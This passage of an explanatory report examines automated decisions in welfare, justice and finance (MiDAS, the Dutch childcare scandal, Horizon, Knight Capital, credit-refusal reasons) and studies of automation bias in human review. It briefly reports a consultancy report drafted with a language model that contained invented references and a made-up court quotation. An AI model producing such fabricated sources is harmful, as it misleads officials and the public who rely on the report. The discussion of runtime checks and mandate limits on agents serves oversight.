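The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that software alone had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. Investigators evidently let thousands of bad findings through. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap between the reversal rates does not measure how much the investigators helped.

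Other published error rates are higher because they cover different cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the findings in an early, partial review were wrong. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. None of these figures measures how often MiDAS was wrong about whether someone had been overpaid. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

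The review examined decisions that nobody had challenged, which American health insurers have not done with their refusals. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, while the percentages in the review imply that roughly 44,000 more fraud findings were wrong. The state auditor found that the agency had not given many people proper notice of the accusation, so they had no fair chance to appeal. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and it has hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

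### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government covers up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income parents, paying in advance and working out the exact entitlement later. In 2013 the tax authority began to score applications with a "risk classification model" trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Software automatically approved applications with low scores. The highest-scoring ones went to an official, who was not told why the model had selected them, and the tax authority suspended the parent's payments as soon as an application was selected.

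An official who knows only that a file is suspicious has to search all of it, and childcare benefit had so many conditions that a search could easily turn up a mistake. Under the authority's "all or nothing" rule, one mistake could cost a family the whole year's benefit. If a parent received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand all €12,000 back, or €500 a month for two years. A proportionate rule would have cost her a few hundred euros. The rule hit poor families hardest because they had received the largest benefits.

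Dutch law did not require this, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the House of Representatives. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised that the authority could reduce the benefit in such cases, and called the strict reading only "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading anyway, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Managers also had a financial reason to be strict, because the authority had received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped the sum every year by reducing incorrect payments.

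Officials also targeted parents without using the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they stopped payments to all the families who used it. They assumed that about 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found that no data supported this figure. In one case they pursued the parents even after concluding that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

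Parents who tried to challenge a decision often could not find out which document was missing. The authority dealt with objections slowly, and the people who handled them were not independent of the first assessor. The authority could label parents who owed more than €3,000 grossly negligent by default, which disqualified them from a repayment plan based on what they could afford. It rejected about two thirds of applications for such plans because of this label or a similar one. Some families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children.

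It is hard to measure how much the model contributed to the harm, because the inquiry's remit excluded the model. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found the model's use of nationality discriminatory and, in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), fined the finance minister €2.75 million. A fairer model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families with a missing signature would still have had to repay a year's benefit.

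The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that parliament and the courts had also failed, and that without changes "the next scandal could easily happen again" (NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024)).

### Why redress has been so slow

The Dutch government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, and the average award by the end of 2025 was about €40,400. The whole operation may cost up to €11.6 billion, because it also covers debts, children and further damages. A quick first check missed 14,805 parents who were recognised as victims after a fuller assessment. Judges ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The government hopes to finish by the end of 2027, ten years after the national ombudsman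 first reported on the problem.

It may also have compensated many people it had not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 recipients were not real victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Many qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their payments without first sending a letter. Records showed that it had sent many of these letters, but ministers did not let the compensation staff use them.

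The minister responsible rejected the claim in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records prove only that a standard letter went out, and that parents could qualify for several overlapping reasons. That is a fair objection to NRC's number, but it doesn't show that the payments were right. She has refused to reassess the cases because that would be impractical and distress parents, so nobody is likely to establish how many of the 43,753 were victims.

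### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the British Post Office scandal, ordinary accounting software called Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting. Prosecutors in England had to show that a computer was reliable until Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. English courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

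The presumption saves time when nobody disputes the computer's output, but a branch manager who disputed Horizon's needed evidence of software faults that only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, were in a position to have. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption, but this did not itself change the law. The presumption matters more as courts see output from AI models, because their mistakes may leave no error message for a defendant to find.

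### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications to decide which ones staff should investigate. The city used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, left out nationality and gender, tested the model for bias and consulted a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the project. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. The City of Amsterdam then wrote in its public register of algorithms that Smart Check treated most groups more equally than existing practice did and was better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

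A 2023 pilot on live applications did not confirm this. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project. The investigators, from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reported that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot. The city abandoned the system.

One likely reason is that the model learned from past investigations. The city knew the result only for people staff had chosen to investigate, so the data showed little about everyone else. Developers can correct a bias they measure in such data and still find a different one among new applicants.

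Amsterdam's precautions kept a bad model out of general use, though they did not produce a working one. The live pilot was the decisive safeguard, because the model had passed its earlier tests. Paperwork alone is less dependable. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of public bodies and found that audits supported accountability where regulation and staff capacity were strong, but became symbolic in fragmented organisations. It also found that impact assessments brought early improvements, which faded once a system was in use because staff put documentation ahead of action.

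Even a fair fraud model will mostly flag innocent people if fraud is rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 applicants are cheating, and a model flags 80% of the cheats and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 800 cheats and 4,950 honest people, so 86% of those flagged would be innocent. In Denmark, 90% of the cases opened because of one welfare model turned out not to be fraud, according to an Amnesty International report described by Fortune (2024). That rate may be tolerable if a flag leads to a short phone call, but not if it stops someone's rent money, as a flag could in the Netherlands.

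### Is it safer to automate grants?

The U.S. Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to find disability applications that staff will probably approve and for which medical evidence should be easy to get. It moves these applications to a faster queue. The agency began using this process, called Quick Disability Determinations, in New England in 2006 and soon extended it to the whole country.

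The design limits the harm from mistakes. A state examiner still decides each case. If the examiner cannot fully approve a selected claim, it goes back to the normal process, and a deserving applicant whom the model misses waits in the normal queue, so neither mistake leads to a refusal. The main risk is unequal waiting, because the model may recognise well-documented illnesses more easily than conditions such as chronic pain. The agency could check for this by comparing waiting times across conditions among people who eventually win benefits.

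Automated approval goes further by removing the examiner. As with insurers' instant approvals, a mistake usually costs the payer money instead of depriving someone of help, which is a strong reason to start with approvals. By the break-even rule, though, if software saves $20 per case and a mistaken grant costs $2,000, it saves money overall only if its error rate is less than one percentage point above the clerks' rate.

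The Dutch case exposes a bigger weakness in the argument, because easy approvals led to both fraud and debts. The tax authority paid claims quickly and, in the early years, sometimes checked them as much as five years later. A Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to collect other benefits from the same authority, and the outcry in 2013 led ministers to demand the crackdown that hurt many parents. Robodebt and MiDAS were also attempts to recover past payments.

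Automating grants is therefore safer only if the agency doesn't make claimants repay money it overpaid by mistake. It could audit a random sample of approvals within weeks, before large overpayments build up. It could also write off overpayments that the claimant had no reason to notice, and require a person to establish intent before anyone alleges fraud. The agency should subtract the cost of these rules from the savings before it decides whether to automate.

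### Language models and agents in government

The best-documented government uses of language models are clerical or advisory. The U.S. Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants using Microsoft Copilot reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In an evaluation by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, published in 2025, staff also reported saving time, but the evaluation found no robust evidence that they had become more productive. Neither result is strong evidence about benefit decisions, where the number of people wrongly refused matters more than the time saved.

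Canada's auditor general tested the tax agency's chatbot in 2025 and found that it answered two of six questions correctly. With so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The same audit found that call-centre staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about personal taxes. An agency with staff that unreliable might improve its service with even a fairly weak chatbot, although training the staff may be the better remedy.

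AI errors have also appeared in a review of an automated welfare system. In 2025 Deloitte reviewed the Australian system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. Its report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt. An academic outside the government first pointed out the false references. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, corrected the report and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000. The government maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

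Other oversight bodies have found gaps in basic supervision. In January 2026 the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify and track safety risks from the AI chat tools its clinicians used. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the Dutch data protection authority has questioned whether about half of the tax authority's algorithms comply with privacy law, and that the tax authority disputes this. NL Times reports that a Dutch state commission has since recommended halting data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place. These warnings do not show how many people the systems have harmed.

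In January 2026 the British government announced that it would work with Anthropic on an AI agent for its main public website, GOV.UK, starting with help for people looking for work. An agent that guides someone through a form could help people who would otherwise give up on a claim. But if it misread a question about earnings, the wrong answer would appear under the claimant's name, and years later an official might treat it as the claimant's false statement. The agency should keep a record of the conversation with the claim, and should not penalise anyone for an error that its agent introduced.

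## Why does finance automate more, and what controls does it use?

Banks and trading firms let software make decisions long before language models existed. Their losses are mostly financial, they can measure the results of many of their decisions, and supervisors have inspected their statistical models for years. Finance has also developed controls that other institutions could copy, although the best-established ones work better for models that predict a number than for AI agents.

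### Why lenders and traders delegated early

A lender that approves 10,000 loans will know within a few years which borrowers repaid. It can compare those results with a model's predictions and correct the model. If it still expects 3% of its loans to fail, it can set money aside to cover the losses. A court could not treat jailing defendants by mistake as an expected loss in the same way.

In 1995, Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from American lenders, introduced software to assess mortgage applications. Three of its researchers, Gates, Perry and Zorn, reported in 2002 that the software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and led to more approvals, especially for underserved borrowers. Freddie Mac had a reason to praise its own product, but it would also have lost money if the software had approved bad loans.

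Card payments happen too quickly for a person to judge each one. Suppose holding a payment costs $5 in staff time and inconvenience, and missing a fraud costs $400. If the check always exposes a fraud, the bank should hold any payment with more than a 1.25% chance of being fraudulent. Most of the payments it holds will be genuine, but customers can usually release them by answering a text message. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, estimated that banks stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two thirds of what criminals attempted. The estimate covers all security measures, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

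A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as Amsterdam knew the results only for the welfare applicants it chose to investigate. A model that wrongly rejects a whole group of good customers can therefore look accurate for years. A lender can test for this by approving a random sample of applicants just below the cutoff score. If 200 of them borrow $5,000 each and 10% repay nothing, the test costs $100,000, minus the interest the others pay.

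### How a bank checks a model

Model risk is the possibility that a bank will lose money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on managing this risk. They replaced it in April 2026, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main steps. For example, a bank might apply these steps to a model that predicts which small businesses will default on a loan.

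The bank first lists the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its risks. A complete inventory also shows which models depend on the same data or assumptions and could fail together.

The bank then rates the model's importance based on its purpose and how much business relies on it. A model used to decide $4 billion of lending needs rigorous checks, while one that forecasts visits to branches may only need to be listed in the inventory and checked occasionally.

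Before the bank uses the model, independent experts normally validate it by examining its design and data and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 3% of 2,000 past borrowers, or 60, would default, and 90 did. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely push the number above 75, so the validators would ask for an explanation. A recession might explain the gap, because it makes many businesses fail at once. If a hospital had examined the design of Epic's original sepsis model in the same way, it might have asked why the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input.

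The guidance calls this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge". The people doing it need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Standing may be the hardest to secure, because a validator sometimes has to tell a profitable department to stop using its model.

Banks keep monitoring a model after launch because customers, products and the economy change. Internal auditors check whether the bank's procedures are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but don't repeat the validation. Banks have to understand and test models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code.

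### Guidance that leaves out language models

The 2026 guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI and AI agents. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI.

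In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework that does cover generative AI and agents. OCC (2026) calls these systems "Super Intelligence", after an executive order that uses the term for AI in general. It suggests that banks classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can initiate transactions may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may also consider whether a decision is reversible, but the framework sets no enforceable requirements. It shows banks what an examiner might ask about an agent, but doesn't specify which answers would be sufficient.

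Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have also received a set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

The United Kingdom has kept a single set of principles for all technologies. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published them in 2023 as SS1/23. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023). In an April 2026 letter to the chancellor, Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank officials, said the principles deliberately included factors relevant to AI and the Bank intended to build on them that year. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though regulated firms are likely to prefer flexibility.

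In October 2026, Singapore issued guidelines that cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including agents. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives two starting dates, one for oversight and another for controls over a system's life cycle. Institutions also remain accountable for AI they buy from others, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

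| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Revised guidance, April 2026 | SS1/23, May 2023 | AI guidelines, October 2026 |
| Who it covers | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use internal models | All financial institutions |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded, with a separate OCC framework for examiners | No separate treatment | Included |
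| When it applies | Now | Since May 2024 | Oversight from October 2027, life-cycle controls from October 2028 |

Singapore has the widest coverage but the longest wait. The British approach does not leave new technology uncovered, but it leaves each bank to work out how to validate a system that writes text instead of predicting a default rate.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some of the worst automation failures in finance involved no predictive model. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because of old code on one server. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order.

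Knight had written software for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The software reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. When marked orders reached that server, Power Peg started running. It could not detect when a customer's order was complete, because years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function.

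In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so marked orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

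Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading within seconds. SEC rules already required brokers to check orders against financial limits before sending them, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under those rules.

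A pre-trade limit works even if nobody knows why the orders are wrong. So does a stop control, if staff may use it before diagnosing the fault. Knight's engineers instead tried to repair a system while it was still trading. Limits sometimes block legitimate orders, but a short delay usually costs little compared with the loss they can prevent.

A benefits agency could likewise cap the number of fraud findings its software may issue before someone reviews a sample. A cap would have limited the early damage from Michigan's MiDAS, but it would not have stopped Robodebt, because officials continued it for years after they knew about the complaints.

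More thorough model validation would probably not have saved Knight, because its order system followed fixed rules and so would fall outside the American definition of a model. Under SS1/23, banks should consider applying relevant controls to complex rule-based methods too, if those methods materially affect business decisions.

### One loan refusal, from score to letter

Lending errors can also harm customers, who may need to challenge a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the main specific reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not sufficient.

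The regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable ways to derive the reasons for a denial from an applicant's score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the stated reasons.

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
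|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Share of card limits used | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| Debts relative to income | 50 | 37 | 50 |
| Total | 175 | 202 | 220 |

The two main reasons under the first method are her card use, where she is 20 points behind, and her short credit history, where she is 15 points behind. Under the second method, they are her payment history and her card use. Both methods describe the same score correctly, but they would lead her to check different records.

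She can't learn from either method what would change the decision. If she improved her card use to the level of someone who barely passed, she would gain 20 points and reach 195, but she would still be refused.

The letter can also describe the score accurately when the score is based on wrong information about her. Suppose her file still shows a card balance that she has paid off, and the correct figure is worth 65 points. Her total should then be 200, which is enough to pass. The specific reason in the letter tells her which record to dispute.

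Complex models are harder to explain because they may not assign separate points to each factor. Lenders can estimate each factor's contribution with Shapley values, which average its effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose that missed payments and a short credit history together lower an applicant's score by 30 points, but neither lowers it alone. High card use lowers it by another 20. Shapley values divide the 30 points equally, so card use appears to be the main reason for the low score, at 20 points against 15 for each of the others.

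If this applicant is 25 points short, reducing her card use would not be enough for her to pass, but showing that the missed payments were an error in her file would restore all 30 points. The letter would therefore list the least useful reason first.

If a lender uses a language model to write the letter, the letter could also give a plausible reason that played no part in the score. The lender could reduce this risk by having the scoring software choose the reasons and the language model only phrase them, then checking that the letter still matches those reasons.

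### Two European rulings on credit scores

EU law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether this rule could apply to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders but did not itself approve or refuse loans.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the agency could say that the bank had made the decision, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

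In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

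That suggestion would help the applicant in the worked example more than either American method. If the lender told her that a lower card balance would have taken her to 200 points, she would know that she was refused the loan because of the outdated balance. However, American applicants receive the reasons or a notice that they can ask for them, while European applicants may have to know already that they can request this information.

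Dun & Bradstreet could still claim that the details were a trade secret, but the court said it must then give them to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest against the customer's. This is better than what happened to the Wisconsin defendant, when even the judge couldn't see how COMPAS had produced the score. It is still a heavy burden on someone who wants a €10 phone contract, since she may have to bring a case to find out whether she has grounds for one.

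### Agents in lending, fraud checks and payments

Before agents became common, British financial firms used AI widely but rarely let it decide alone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of uses low in importance and 16% high. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because someone else had built it.

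Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC, a US bank supervisor, as saying that banks may consider expanding their use of generative AI and agents for "material financial decisions". The OCC also warned that these systems are hard to explain and that the industry's methods for validating them are still developing.

In November 2026, the FCA observed that firms were moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). It was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Providers have to work out which of these activities need authorisation.

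Few public results exist for agents, and the clearest measurements come from earlier machine-learning systems. HSBC has reported that an anti-money-laundering system it developed with Google found two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous rules and generated about 60% fewer alerts. Fewer false alerts would free investigators for other cases and spare customers needless questions. But banks seldom learn whether the people they report were criminals, so the result mostly shows that HSBC's investigators agreed with the system more often.

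Anti-money-laundering work also offers customers less protection than lending does. American and British laws generally prevent a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious. If an AI system flags a customer's account, she may therefore lose it without learning why, even though the same bank would have to explain why it refused her a credit card. When customers can't challenge a decision, the bank needs to find its own mistakes, for example by having investigators review a random sample of flagged accounts without seeing the system's conclusion.

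In lending, a bank may also notice an AI agent's savings long before its mistakes. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company sells decision software to banks, warns in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) that a lender can automate more cases and still harm its business if the system approves bad loans. He has a product to sell, but the warning is sound because the bank can see the share of cases handled without staff on the first day, while defaults may take a year or more to appear.

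Payments need faster protection, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with banks and technology firms on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. The framework places a check between an agent's proposed action and its execution, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). The check compares the action with the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records it. If an agent allowed to pay invoices up to $10,000 tried to send $50,000, the request would fail before any money moved. This applies the lesson of Knight Capital to agents. Firms have tested the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, but these tests do not establish how often it stops a harmful action.

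A mandate limit cannot detect a fraudulent $9,000 invoice, because the payment is within the limit. Firms would need a separate check that the supplier and the debt were real. A bank also cannot enforce a limit on a customer's own agent if the agent logs in with the customer's password, because the bank cannot tell the agent from the customer. In November 2026, MAS chief Chia Der Jiun warned people not to share their login details with agents (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check an agent's identity and authority.

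### AI in financial audits

External auditors examine a company's accounts and give investors an opinion on them. AI is attractive for this work because people can test only a small sample of transactions. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of including an error. Software can screen every entry, but if it flags 1% of a million entries, the auditors have 10,000 to investigate. How well the audit works then depends on which flags they pursue.

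In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the country's six largest audit firms generally did not formally measure how automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. Some firms tracked how often staff used the tools, but frequent use doesn't show that auditors found more errors. Banks that apply model risk management would have to compare a model's predictions with outcomes. Audit firms could do something similar by planting known errors in test accounts and comparing how many teams find with and without the tool.

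Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee for the Australian report on jobseeker penalties, which contained invented references. The firm had failed to check the report, although its business depends on checking other people's work. The report was consultancy work rather than an audit, so the episode is not evidence about the quality of Deloitte's audits.

The original report listed 141 references and the corrected one 127. If 14 of the original references were invented, Deloitte or the government could have checked 20 at random in an afternoon, with about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 14.

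## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Invented references like Deloitte's are easy to catch. Most mistakes that reviewers have to find are harder to see, such as a tumour that the software did not mark or a low risk score for a child in danger. In experiments, even very experienced reviewers often accept such mistakes. They tend to do better when they have information that the system lacked.

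### Why reviewers miss errors

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Warning staff about automation bias could therefore lead them to reject good advice.

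Much of the problem comes from limited attention. In a 2010 review described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey found that people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip independent checks. Time pressure has a similar effect. A caseworker who must approve 200 drafts in eight hours has 2.4 minutes for each, too little to read a medical report.

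Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. If a system errs in one case in 500, a reviewer who reads 40 files a day will meet an error about once every two and a half weeks. All the other checks confirm that the system was right, so skimming starts to seem sensible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking people to look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Checking a benefit decision is a different task, but a reviewer who rarely finds errors has the same reason to stop looking early.

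Reviewers can also overturn correct outputs, which the break-even rule left out. Suppose the system errs in a fraction e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors but wrongly overturns a fraction f of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

Suppose the system errs in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of correct outputs. Review lowers the error rate only if de is greater than (1 − e)f. If the system errs in one case in 500 and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors, review adds more errors than it removes when the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about one in 830 correct outputs. With the same catch rate and a system that errs in 10% of cases, the limit is one in 15. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer, unless the errors the reviewer catches are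 much more serious than the ones they add.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. Evidence from other fields is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about trainees, but relies largely on opinion and survey papers.

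### Doctors who receive faulty advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

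The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. It does show that training doctors and letting them choose whether to use the tool were not enough to protect them from its mistakes.

Radiologists showed the same weakness in an earlier experiment. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

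| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap may come from differences between the mammograms. The researchers also made up the suggestions instead of using a real product.

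In a later British experiment with a commercial AI system, ten readers examined the same cases twice, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, reports that the readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of those 14 cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six, according to AuntMinnie's July 2026 report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely with AI.

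False alarms had the opposite effect. When the AI marked something suspicious on a healthy woman's mammogram, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% without AI. They could look at a mark and dismiss it, but when the AI missed a cancer, no mark prompted them to look again. The problem is worse at an agency whose reviewers see only the cases its software flags, because they never see the ones it missed.

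In a third experiment, in Milan, researchers changed 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists who used them. The radiologists followed the altered ratings in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

These experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, so a tool can cause automation bias and still be worth using. Other trials with real AI output were also more encouraging. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)). In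 *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses. Doctors overseeing the AI usually noticed them, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall.

### Are people and AI better together?

A person who reviews an AI's output can do better than an unaided person and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most human review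 works.

The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. In one of three tasks in an experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

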